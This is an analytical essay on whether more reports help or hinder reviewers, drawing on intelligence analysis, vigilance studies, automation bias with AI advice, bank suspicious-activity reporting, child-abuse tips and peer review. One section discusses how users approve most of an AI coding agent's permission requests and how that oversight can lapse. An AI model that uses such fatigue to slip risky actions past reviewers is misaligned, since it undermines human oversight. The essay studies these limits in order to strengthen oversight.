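Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, presented these findings to intelligence analysts in an internal journal in 1979 and again in his book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). According to the summary that Intel Today's *Intelligence* (2016) reprints, once an experienced analyst has the minimum information needed for an informed judgement, further information generally increases confidence but not accuracy. Heuer describes all 32 judges in Oskamp's study as psychologists, which overstates their expertise.

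Heuer's chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA, 1999) distinguishes kinds of information by what they do for the analyst. More detail about factors the analyst has already considered and facts about factors that hardly influence the judgement add almost nothing to accuracy. Heuer thought these two kinds made up most of what analysts receive. Corrections to the value of an important factor do help, as does evidence about which factors matter and how they are connected.

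Whether more reports help depends on the question. To assess whether an army division is ready for combat, analysts apply an agreed procedure to facts about the division, so a missing or wrong fact makes the answer worse. No agreed procedure exists for predicting what a foreign government will do next, so the answer depends largely on the analyst's own assumptions, and extra reports can seem to confirm almost any of them. For this reason, Heuer objected to the common comparison of intelligence to a mosaic that becomes clear once someone has collected enough pieces. He thought analysts usually form the picture first and then select pieces that fit. He preferred to compare the analyst to a doctor, who forms several hypotheses and orders the tests that would distinguish between them.

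Heuer also reviewed experiments on how well experts understand their own judgements. In one, stock-market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities from a list of financial measures, then explained how much weight they had given each measure. In such studies, a statistical model fitted to an expert's predictions described them better than the expert's explanation did. Experts believed they were using many factors when a few accounted for most of their decisions. A reviewer who signs a statement that they considered all the material may sincerely believe it and be wrong, so the statement is poor evidence of a thorough check.

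The best evidence that more information does not always make people overconfident comes from forecasting. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events. The forecasts came from a three-year tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. As information came in, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percent, and by about 1 percent if they had received training and worked in teams. The training took about an hour and halved overconfidence over the following year.

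This study is far larger than Oskamp's or Slovic's, and its subject is much closer to intelligence work. But its forecasters received news as events approached, which often settles part of the question, whereas Oskamp's judges received more background on a man whose answers did not change. The forecasters also gave numerical probabilities and received scores for them. Heuer noted that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, and the same must be true of many people who approve machine-generated reports, since nobody follows up most of their approvals. These differences suggest that more reading tends to make people overconfident when it adds background detail and nobody tells them how they did.

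### Does too much information make decisions worse?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that decisions improve with volume up to a point and then get worse, so a graph of quality against volume looks like an upside-down U. The psychologists Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert proposed a version of this in *Human Information Processing* (1967). In some of the experiments behind it, players in a simulated conflict received messages at different rates, and the researchers scored how many separate considerations the players distinguished and connected. The scores rose as the message rate increased, then fell. However, the scores measured how complex the players' reasoning was, and reasoning can be simple and still correct.

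In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974), Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn tested how the amount of information affects which brand people choose. Students chose from 4, 8 or 12 brands of laundry detergent, with 2, 4 or 6 facts about each. A choice was correct if the student picked the brand closest to an ideal they had described beforehand. The researchers concluded that students with more information felt more satisfied and certain but chose less well.

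Several critics, including J. Edward Russo, William Wilkie and John Summers, objected to Jacoby's analysis almost at once. Russo called his paper *More Information Is Better*. The main problem is that a student who picks at random is right 25 percent of the time with four brands but only 8 percent with twelve, so the share of correct choices should fall as brands are added, even if the extra information does no harm. Jacoby had also multiplied brands by facts to get one measure of load, which hid their separate effects. Once the critics separated the two, more facts about each brand appeared to help.

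Jacoby and his colleagues defended their research in a reply to critics, but he later came to agree with those critics in part. In *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984) he concluded that experimenters can overload consumers, but that consumers left to themselves generally stop reading before that happens. In the meantime, Naresh Malhotra had run an experiment on choosing a house, and found that decisions got worse when people had ten or more houses to compare, or fifteen or more facts about each.

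The downturn does occur in some laboratory tasks, but nobody has found a general volume at which it begins, and the original detergent study is weak evidence for it. Jacoby's later argument is also less reassuring for oversight than for shopping, because a shopper who stops after three facts still gets a usable detergent, while a reviewer who stops after the first page may still have to approve the whole report.

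### Looking for errors that are rare

The readers discussed so far form one judgement from a lot of material. Most reviewers of machine output instead check many separate items, nearly all of them correct, to find the few that are wrong.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in one-second steps and occasionally jumped two steps. People watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour, or about once in every 150 steps. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Performance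 did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and it declined less when they were told after each double jump whether they had caught it.

Mackworth's figures may exaggerate the decline in ordinary review, because a double jump lasts only a moment, while a report stays available until someone has dealt with it. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, describes a test without that time limit. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and each image stayed on the screen until they answered. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images in which they had found nothing.

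This matters when a system improves, because its errors become rarer. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 reports missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers. If half of the reports were wrong, they would miss 35 of the 500 errors. If only 1 percent were wrong, they would miss 3 of the 10. The better system is still much safer, but it makes 50 times fewer errors while the number missed falls only by a factor of about 12. Unlike the patent examiners in the previous section, who caught less because they had less time, Wolfe's volunteers caught less even with no time limit.

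*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, offered a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who have pressed the "nothing there" key a hundred times press it again by reflex, and many notice their mistake immediately. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then repeated the test with harder images, closer to real luggage, and people still missed many rare targets despite being able to correct themselves.

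The effect also appears among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers in the clinic, but only 12 percent when they read the same images as a separate set, half of which showed cancer.

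Some of this behaviour is reasonable. If only one item in a hundred is bad, an ambiguous shadow is probably harmless, and reporting every such shadow would raise far more false alarms than true ones. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that people at low prevalence could still tell targets from harmless objects about as well as when targets were more common, but demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. An employer who wants fewer bad items missed has to offset that habit deliberately. These experiments all involved visual searches, and a wrong date in a fluent paragraph may be harder to spot than a wrench in a suitcase, because it looks correct until someone checks the source.

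### Relying on a system that is usually right

Reviewers of machine-generated reports also see the system's answer before they form their own. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

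Missing a problem because the system did not report it is a different error from accepting a false statement because it came from the system. More reading time helps with the second error only if the reader uses that time to check the gauges.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

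A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had already completed about 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, and the others scored about 85 percent. Substantial automation bias remained after the training, but the trial could not measure whether training reduced it because every doctor had been trained.

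Explanations often fail to help, although they are probably the most popular remedy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when the answers came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers that came with sources they could consult, or with an explanation that contradicted itself.

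The effort of disagreeing also affects how well people review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's labels on images. Those who had to correct any label they marked as wrong accepted more wrong labels than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were more sceptical of AI also found errors more reliably. Many organisations similarly make disagreeing harder by letting reviewers approve a report with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

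Making people commit to an answer before they see the system's can reduce overreliance on it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that this and similar obstacles reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people disliked the designs that helped them most. The approach also loses much of the time the system was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to do at least part of the original work.

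Relying on AI may also weaken the skill that checking requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. In a quiz right afterwards, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. Some people who used the assistant to ask about concepts still scored well, but they had chosen to work that way and may already have differed from the rest. The quiz measured what people learned in one short session, so it doesn't show how relying on AI affects experts over years.

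### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, for example by editing files or running commands) combine these problems. Many stop and ask for permission before an action that could do damage. Over a working day, the user sees many similar requests, most of them harmless, each with a recommended answer and a button that lets the work continue.

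Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, stated in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. It treated this as a sign of approval fatigue and introduced software that decides some of the requests for the user.

The figure is consistent with both inattentive and attentive users. If 5 of every 100 requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 95. A user who approves 93 might have refused all 5 bad requests and 2 good ones, or refused 7 good requests and approved all 5 bad ones.

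| Out of 100 requests | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 93 | 93 |
| Bad requests refused | 5 | 0 |
| Good requests refused | 2 | 7 |

If fewer than 5 in 100 requests are bad, which seems likely for ordinary programming, even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 95 in 100. Users also refuse harmless requests because they have changed their minds or want the job done differently, so a refusal doesn't prove that they were reviewing carefully.

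Recording how long users spend on each request would help show whether they read it, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. The same reasoning applies to officers who approve air strikes within seconds. But a quick approval can also be sound if the user has seen the same command fifty times. A company would still need to know what share of bad requests users refuse, which it can estimate only by finding out afterwards which requests were bad or by planting some that it knows to be bad.

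Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), suggests that approval rates may also be a poor measure of oversight. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from judging each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That may be a better use of limited attention when a user can undo a mistake, but it doesn't protect against an action that does its damage before anyone can interrupt.

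## Can a larger number of reports tell the recipient less?

Even a reader who never tires and never defers to a machine can learn less from a larger number of reports. A system usually reports more cases by accepting weaker evidence, so each report is a less reliable sign of a true case. The size of this drop in reliability depends on how rare true cases are.

### Base rates, precision and recall

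Suppose a system searches 10 million payment records for 100 that involve a crime. The base rate, the share of all records that are true cases, is 1 in 100,000. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the system flags.

At a strict setting, the system has a recall of 99 percent, so it flags 99 of the 100 true cases. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, which produces about 10,000 false alarms among the other 9,999,900 records, so only about 1 percent of the flags are true. At a looser setting, the system flags all 100 true cases and its false-alarm rate rises to 1 percent.

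| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 99 | 100 |
| False alarms (about) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Precision | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hours to check every flag at 20 minutes each | 3,400 | 33,400 |
| True cases found in 1,000 random checks | 10 | 1 |

Loosening the setting catches one more true case and adds about 90,000 false alarms. An organisation that has time for 1,000 checks and picks flags at random finds about ten true cases at the strict setting and about one at the loose setting. For half of the strict system's flags to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. A supplier who quotes only recall tells the buyer very little, because any system can reach 100 percent recall by flagging every record.

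Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a record is a true case. This factor is 990 at the strict setting and 100 at the loose setting. If a system flags everything, the factor is 1 and the reader learns nothing from a flag.

Most of the loss disappears if reports arrive reliably ranked. Loosening a threshold normally keeps all the old flags and adds weaker ones. A reviewer who checks the 1,000 strongest flags therefore checks the same 1,000 at either setting and finds the same true cases, probably more than ten. Even if the system only marked which flags would have passed the strict setting, the reviewer could choose from those and still find about ten. The loss therefore comes from mixing strong and weak reports without labels, and a less accurate ranking prevents less of it.

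### Fines that make banks report too much

In many reporting systems the sender chooses the threshold for reporting, and may have good reasons to set it too low. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or another crime. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not work around a fixed rule. A bank may pay a heavy fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but it pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

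Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of what follows from this. A transaction is laundering with probability α. A bank that monitors it receives a high or low signal, which is right with probability δ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering is then:

- after a high signal, αδ ÷ (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))
- after a low signal, α(1 − δ) ÷ (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

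The bank decides whether to report. The government sees whether there is a report but cannot see the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If it prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose that 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, 108 give a high signal, and 9 of those (8.3 percent) are laundering. The other 892 give a low signal, and 1 of them is laundering. If the bank reports only the high signals, a report raises the probability of laundering from 1 percent to 8.3 percent. If it reports all 1,000, the probability stays at 1 percent and the reports are useless for choosing whom to investigate.

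The size of the fine determines which transactions the bank reports. Suppose a report costs $50 to file and the government would uncover 5 percent of unreported laundering. The bank reports a transaction when the expected fine for not reporting it is more than $50. It therefore reports a transaction with a high signal once the fine exceeds $12,000 (8.3 percent × 5 percent × $12,000 = $50), and one with a low signal once the fine exceeds $892,000. A fine between the two amounts produces informative reports, and a larger one makes the bank report everything.

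Takáts proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report, since every needless report makes the others less useful. With a $500 fee, the bank in the example would start reporting everything at a fine of about $9.8 million instead of $892,000. Less intuitively, he also found that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, so it is more likely to uncover what a bank left out, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. If the government uncovered 10 percent of unreported laundering, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $446,000. Takáts therefore considered the higher fines in the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, an understandable mistake.

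The model's most doubtful assumption is that the government cannot see how suspicious the bank was. Real suspicious activity reports include a written narrative, which can show whether the bank is seriously worried or is filing only to protect itself. If the government can tell the difference, it can in effect rank the reports, and extra ones do much less harm. The assumption is more realistic when machine-generated alerts arrive without scores, or when every narrative uses the same alarming phrases.

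Rewards can have the same effect as fines. In Narayanan's collection, for example, employers learned less from tailored cover letters once AI made them easy to write.

### How investigators use suspicious activity reports

Takáts pointed to American trends that fit the model. Fines rose over about ten years, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". These trends only weakly support the model, because many other things affect the number of prosecutions, including prosecutors' other work after 2001. Takáts published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011.

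A stronger test comes from Italy, where researchers could compare inspected banks, before and after the inspection, with banks that were not inspected. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authority followed up with some action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf argument would suggest. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, at least at the level Italian banks faced. This is compatible with the model, in which fines do harm only above a certain size.

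American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not the firm suspects anything. Checking each suspicious activity report for 20 minutes would take 1.6 million hours a year, the work of about 1,200 analysts checking reports six hours a day, 220 days a year.

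Investigators mostly search the reports instead of reading them as they arrive. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in the year. Users of its own search tool made 2.5 million of them, and the rest came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. The search count does not show how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone opened.

The best evidence on what the reports contribute concerns the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. Its investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases. In 88.6 percent of new cases, the main subject had at least one bank filing of some type, and 79.7 percent of those cases involved a suspicious activity report, or about 71 percent of all new cases. But only 11.7 percent of new investigations began with a bank filing of any type, and nearly nine in ten of those began with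 a suspicious activity report. So about one investigation in ten started because of such a report. In most of the others, the reports were already on file when investigators searched for them.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the extreme version of crying wolf, in which reports carry no information. Even if every report named a different person, a year's reports at the 2025 rate would cover about 2 percent of American adults, and ten years' reports would cover less than a fifth. A group in which about 71 percent have a report is clearly unusual, but part of the gap has other explanations. People with large and complicated finances attract both bank reports and tax investigators, and investigators may prefer cases that come with a paper trail.

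FinCEN's evidence from the FBI is a weaker measure of usefulness. Between 15 and 48 percent of active investigations in five FBI programmes had links to bank filings, but a link can be a routine cash report that made no difference to the case. In those programmes, FBI subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports during the year, equivalent to about 0.4 percent of the number filed. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 91 percent found the data valuable. It warns that the response rate was low. People who never found the data useful were also probably less likely to be using the tool.

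### Tips about child abuse

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which passes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the police. Federal law requires American technology companies to report material they become aware of. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. NCMEC classed about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

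The number of reports depends on the law as well as on the amount of abuse. In 2024 Congress extended companies' reporting duty to cover the online enticement and sex trafficking of children, and in 2025 reports in these categories grew by 158 and 323 percent respectively. NCMEC believes that these reports now give a more realistic picture of trafficking, which companies had previously reported only by choice. More reports can therefore reveal abuse that was already happening, but an outsider cannot conclude from the increase that crime rose.

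The total number of reports can be misleading. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained nothing police could act on. Without them, the increase from 2024 to 2025 would have been about sixfold rather than 22-fold.

Amazon had found the material by scanning data it collected for training AI models and comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse images. After Bloomberg broke the story, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained that the reports therefore concerned known images of real victims. It added that people who saw the published totals could easily have thought the images were AI-generated. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon did not disclose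 where the files came from, and NCMEC found the reports "inactionable". Amazon replied that it scans cautiously and that this type of scan cannot supply the detail that its consumer services can.

A true report can therefore be useless to the police. Presumably almost all of the Amazon reports identified genuine abuse material, so they had high precision as defined above, but they didn't identify a suspect, a victim who could be located, or a place. More than 10 percent of all company reports in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened, and Amazon's could account for about half of those. Companies could partly fix the problem themselves, since NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon, the dating app Grindr and the AI company xAI in the first months of 2026.

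Investigators have also complained about tips from social media companies. During a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting. This explanation, from a sender of reports, matches the mechanism in Takáts's model. But both sides had a stake in the trial's outcome, and neither gave a verifiable figure for the share of bad tips.

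German figures allow a better test of whether tips got worse as they multiplied. NCMEC's tips to the federal criminal police, the BKA, rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024. According to the Bundestag (2025), 89,336 of the tips in 2023, or 49.6 percent, concerned a possible crime under German law. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 106,353, or 51.7 percent. The number of tips grew by 14 percent from 2023 to 2024 and the relevant share rose slightly, so these tips did not become less informative in the way the model predicts.

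The BKA was still overwhelmed. Its president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse* that it forwarded cases to state police forces only about 16,000 times in 2024. A forwarded case may combine several tips, so this does not mean that 90,000 relevant tips led nowhere. But even with a stable share of relevant tips, staff had thousands more to examine each year, and they had to read the irrelevant half to know it was irrelevant.

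Checking can grow more slowly than the number of tips if many tips repeat one another. NCMEC received 29.4 million images in 2025, 48 percent of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28 percent of them unique. Images of one child have turned up in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once a person has labelled a file, software recognises every later copy, so staff can spend their time on new images, which are more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

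### A journal with 42 percent more submissions

Academic journals also receive reports from outside, and the management journal *Organization Science* has examined its own records. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42 percent higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The editors describe the earlier period as "before ChatGPT", but it includes a full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the comparison understates its effect.

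Abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. On a bell curve, a drop of that size goes from the middle to roughly the hardest tenth. The score does not measure whether the research is sound. AI-heavy abstracts were better on some other measures, with more specific detail and less hedging.

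Editors' decisions are more informative because editors judge the research. The journal used a detection tool to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. The tool can misjudge a single text but should be reasonably reliable across thousands.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
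| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors handled about 8 submissions for each invitation to revise when the AI score was below 30 percent, and about 22 when it was above that. Still, 55 of the submissions with heavier AI use were good enough to revise, and a ban on such submissions would have excluded them.

AI may not have made individual papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing, the link between AI and editorial decisions disappeared. The authors who relied most on AI probably wrote papers that would have fared badly anyway, and AI helped them submit more often. Incentives also seem to matter. After ChatGPT appeared, AI-assisted submissions increased more at business schools that had responded most strongly to an influential ranking based on publication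 counts, introduced in 2005, than at similar schools. These authors gain from a published paper and lose little from a rejected one, much as a bank can be fined for failing to report but risks nothing by filing a needless report.

To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60, according to Cohen in *AI is flooding peer review*. Its editorial staff therefore grew faster than its submissions. Even so, some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

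Peer reviews are also reports, and the journal editor is their recipient. AI is now detectable in more than 30 percent of reviews typed into the journal's system. Reviews with heavy AI use focus on theory and cover data less. Cohen adds that editors' decisions correlated with human-written reviews but not with AI-heavy ones, even though the editors probably did not know which were which. An editor who receives three reviews, one of them largely written by AI, may therefore have only two that help with the decision.

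### False reports and repairs that nobody has time for

Recipients may complain of too many reports because false ones waste their time on checking, or because there are more true ones than they can act on. The difference is clear with software security flaws, where someone has to confirm that each reported flaw exists and then write a fix.

Suppose volunteers who maintain a program have 40 hours a week between them. Checking a report takes two hours and repairing a real flaw takes eight. Here are two possible weeks with 20 reports each:

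| | Mostly false reports | Mostly true reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 1 | 16 |
| Hours of checking | 40 | 40 |
| Hours of repair | 8 | 128 |
| Total hours | 48 | 168 |
| Total if a filter removed every false report | 10 | 160 |

A perfect filter solves the problem when most reports are false, but it saves 8 hours out of 168 when most are true. The maintainers then need more people or a faster way to produce repairs. Although the reports have become much more accurate, the overload is more than three times as large. It is also more dangerous, because each unrepaired flaw is real and an attacker may find it too.

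The mix appears to have shifted in this direction for at least one prominent project, curl, a widely used program for transferring data. During 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and in January 2026 the project ended its cash rewards for reports. By that spring he was describing fewer worthless reports and a large number of others, many of them good. His account is consistent with AI tools getting better at finding real flaws, but ending the rewards could also have driven away people who sent junk for money. One developer's experience is not enough to establish the mix across other software projects.

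### When over-reporting is worthwhile

The main argument for over-reporting is that a missed case may do far more harm than a wasted check. If a 20-minute check costs $20, a flag with a 1 percent chance of being true is worth checking when finding a true case is worth more than $2,000. At 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to $20,000, and preventing a murder or rescuing a child is worth much more than that.

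However, these averages hide how much it costs to find the last case. In the example with 10 million records, moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds about 90,000 flags and one true case. Checking all the added flags would cost about $1.8 million and take 30,000 hours. An organisation might reasonably pay that to find one more abused child, but it would have to fund the extra checks. If it loosens the setting and still has time for only 1,000 random checks, it finds one case instead of ten, because false flags take up time that might have uncovered true cases. The serious harm of missing a case is then a reason to hire more checkers or rank the flags before loosening the setting.

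The other argument is that an archive may prove useful later, and the tax investigators' heavy use of bank reports supports it. A flag nearly worthless as an alarm can be strong evidence about someone already under suspicion, because guilt is much more common among suspects. At the loose setting, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 100. This raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000 for a record picked from all 10 million. If investigators already think a person has a 10 percent chance of being guilty, the flag raises that to about 92 percent, provided it is independent of whatever made them suspicious.

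An archive loses this value as senders report less selectively. If banks reported every customer, the archive would still supply names, addresses and account numbers, but investigators could infer nothing from a customer's presence in it. Such archives also hold reports on many innocent people. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Republican presidential candidate, for money laundering. Intelligence agencies have also cited the value of an archive to defend bulk interception, where the archives are far larger.

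An archive is also no use as a warning, because it helps only an investigator who already has a name to search for. Somebody needed to read the 53,000 urgent tips about children when they arrived.

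## Did intelligence agencies learn more by collecting more?

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States, although American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that officials had the relevant material, mixed in with far more that was irrelevant. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and everything else "noise".

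One signal was a message from September 1941, in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers translated it in October. The message looked like a plan for bombers after the attack, but at the time it was one of many Japanese enquiries about ships in various ports, and officers who saw it could take it as a sign that Japanese spies were thorough.

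Wohlstetter's noise included good evidence for other things Japan might do, such as attacking South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, so an officer with time to read every message could still have drawn the wrong conclusion. Some historians doubt that the signals were there. David Kahn, who wrote about codebreaking, objected in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that the Americans had collected too little, because no message they had read mentioned an attack on the base. The US Navy had intercepted Japanese naval messages in a code it could not yet read, and translators who worked through them after the war found hints of the operation.

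In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the people who collect raw information seldom made the crucial mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures. Analysts sometimes did, and the decision-makers who received their work did most often. If Betts is right, collecting more would have prevented few of these failures. He still saw overload as a problem, because he thought heavy workloads left officials too little time to think. But his argument about collection is based on famous failures, so it leaves out attacks that were stopped because an agency had collected the right message.

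### What NSA analysts wrote about volume

Much of the internal evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013. The NSA is the main American agency for signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.

In 2004 the NSA held more than 85 billion records of phone and online calls and was adding 125 million a day, according to internal newsletter articles summarised in The Intercept's *Drowning in Information*. Only half of its roughly 2,300 foreign-language assignments had qualified staff, and a division chief wrote that the agency also had too few analysts to monitor the networks it had hacked into. Yet the newsletter credited call records with helping to capture two senior al-Qaeda operatives. Software can search billions of records of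 who called whom, but someone who knows the language has to listen to a recorded conversation, so the agency could cope with one type of material and be overwhelmed by another.

By 2011 several NSA analysts were writing columns about overload for the agency's intranet. In NSA's *The SIGINT Philosopher* (2011), one of them warned of "analysis paralysis" and compared colleagues to a shopper who cannot choose between jams. Two writers quoted Herbert Simon on the scarcity of attention. Another used the idea of channel capacity from 1950s psychology to ask whether thousands of analysts together have a limit on how much information they can process, and how they would know if they had passed it. He doubted that computers would help, because in his experience more computing power tended to give people more to deal with.

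The documents differ on how serious the problem was. The Intercept, which published about a dozen of them in 2015, noted that some writers acknowledged the overload but thought the agency was adjusting well. One document introduced half a dozen tools intended to reduce the time analysts spent searching. In a 2011 interview, a deputy director said that the agency had "massive reserves of information" it could not exploit, though he was optimistic about overcoming such obstacles. The American intelligence budget for 2013 included $48.6 million for projects on coping with information overload. This funding shows that managers took the complaint seriously, but it doesn't show whether the projects worked.

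In a column from January 2012, the writer admitted that he had tried to find out which sources of telephone records mattered most, in case storage ran out and the agency had to switch something off, but couldn't because there were no measurements. He repeated a running joke that the only way to learn whether a source matters is to shut it off and see if anyone screams. Without such measurements, an agency can't know whether collecting more records will help or get in the way.

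GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, described the problem to its staff in an introductory slideshow. An analyst who gets three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but if the analyst gets three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, "that's probably not much use". The larger set contains ten times as many good leads, but an analyst who has time to check only three, chosen at random, has about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. The slide is a teaching example, not a measurement, and it assumes that nothing distinguishes the good leads from the rest.

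### Intercepts that nobody opened

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described its own backlog in two secret papers of 2010. In the first, a draft dated 12 February, MI5 told the Cabinet Office and the Treasury that it could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully". It warned of a real risk that staff would fail to find life-saving intelligence in data they already held, according to The Intercept, which obtained both papers from Snowden. In the second, from March, MI5 blamed the backlog on a lack of staff and tools.

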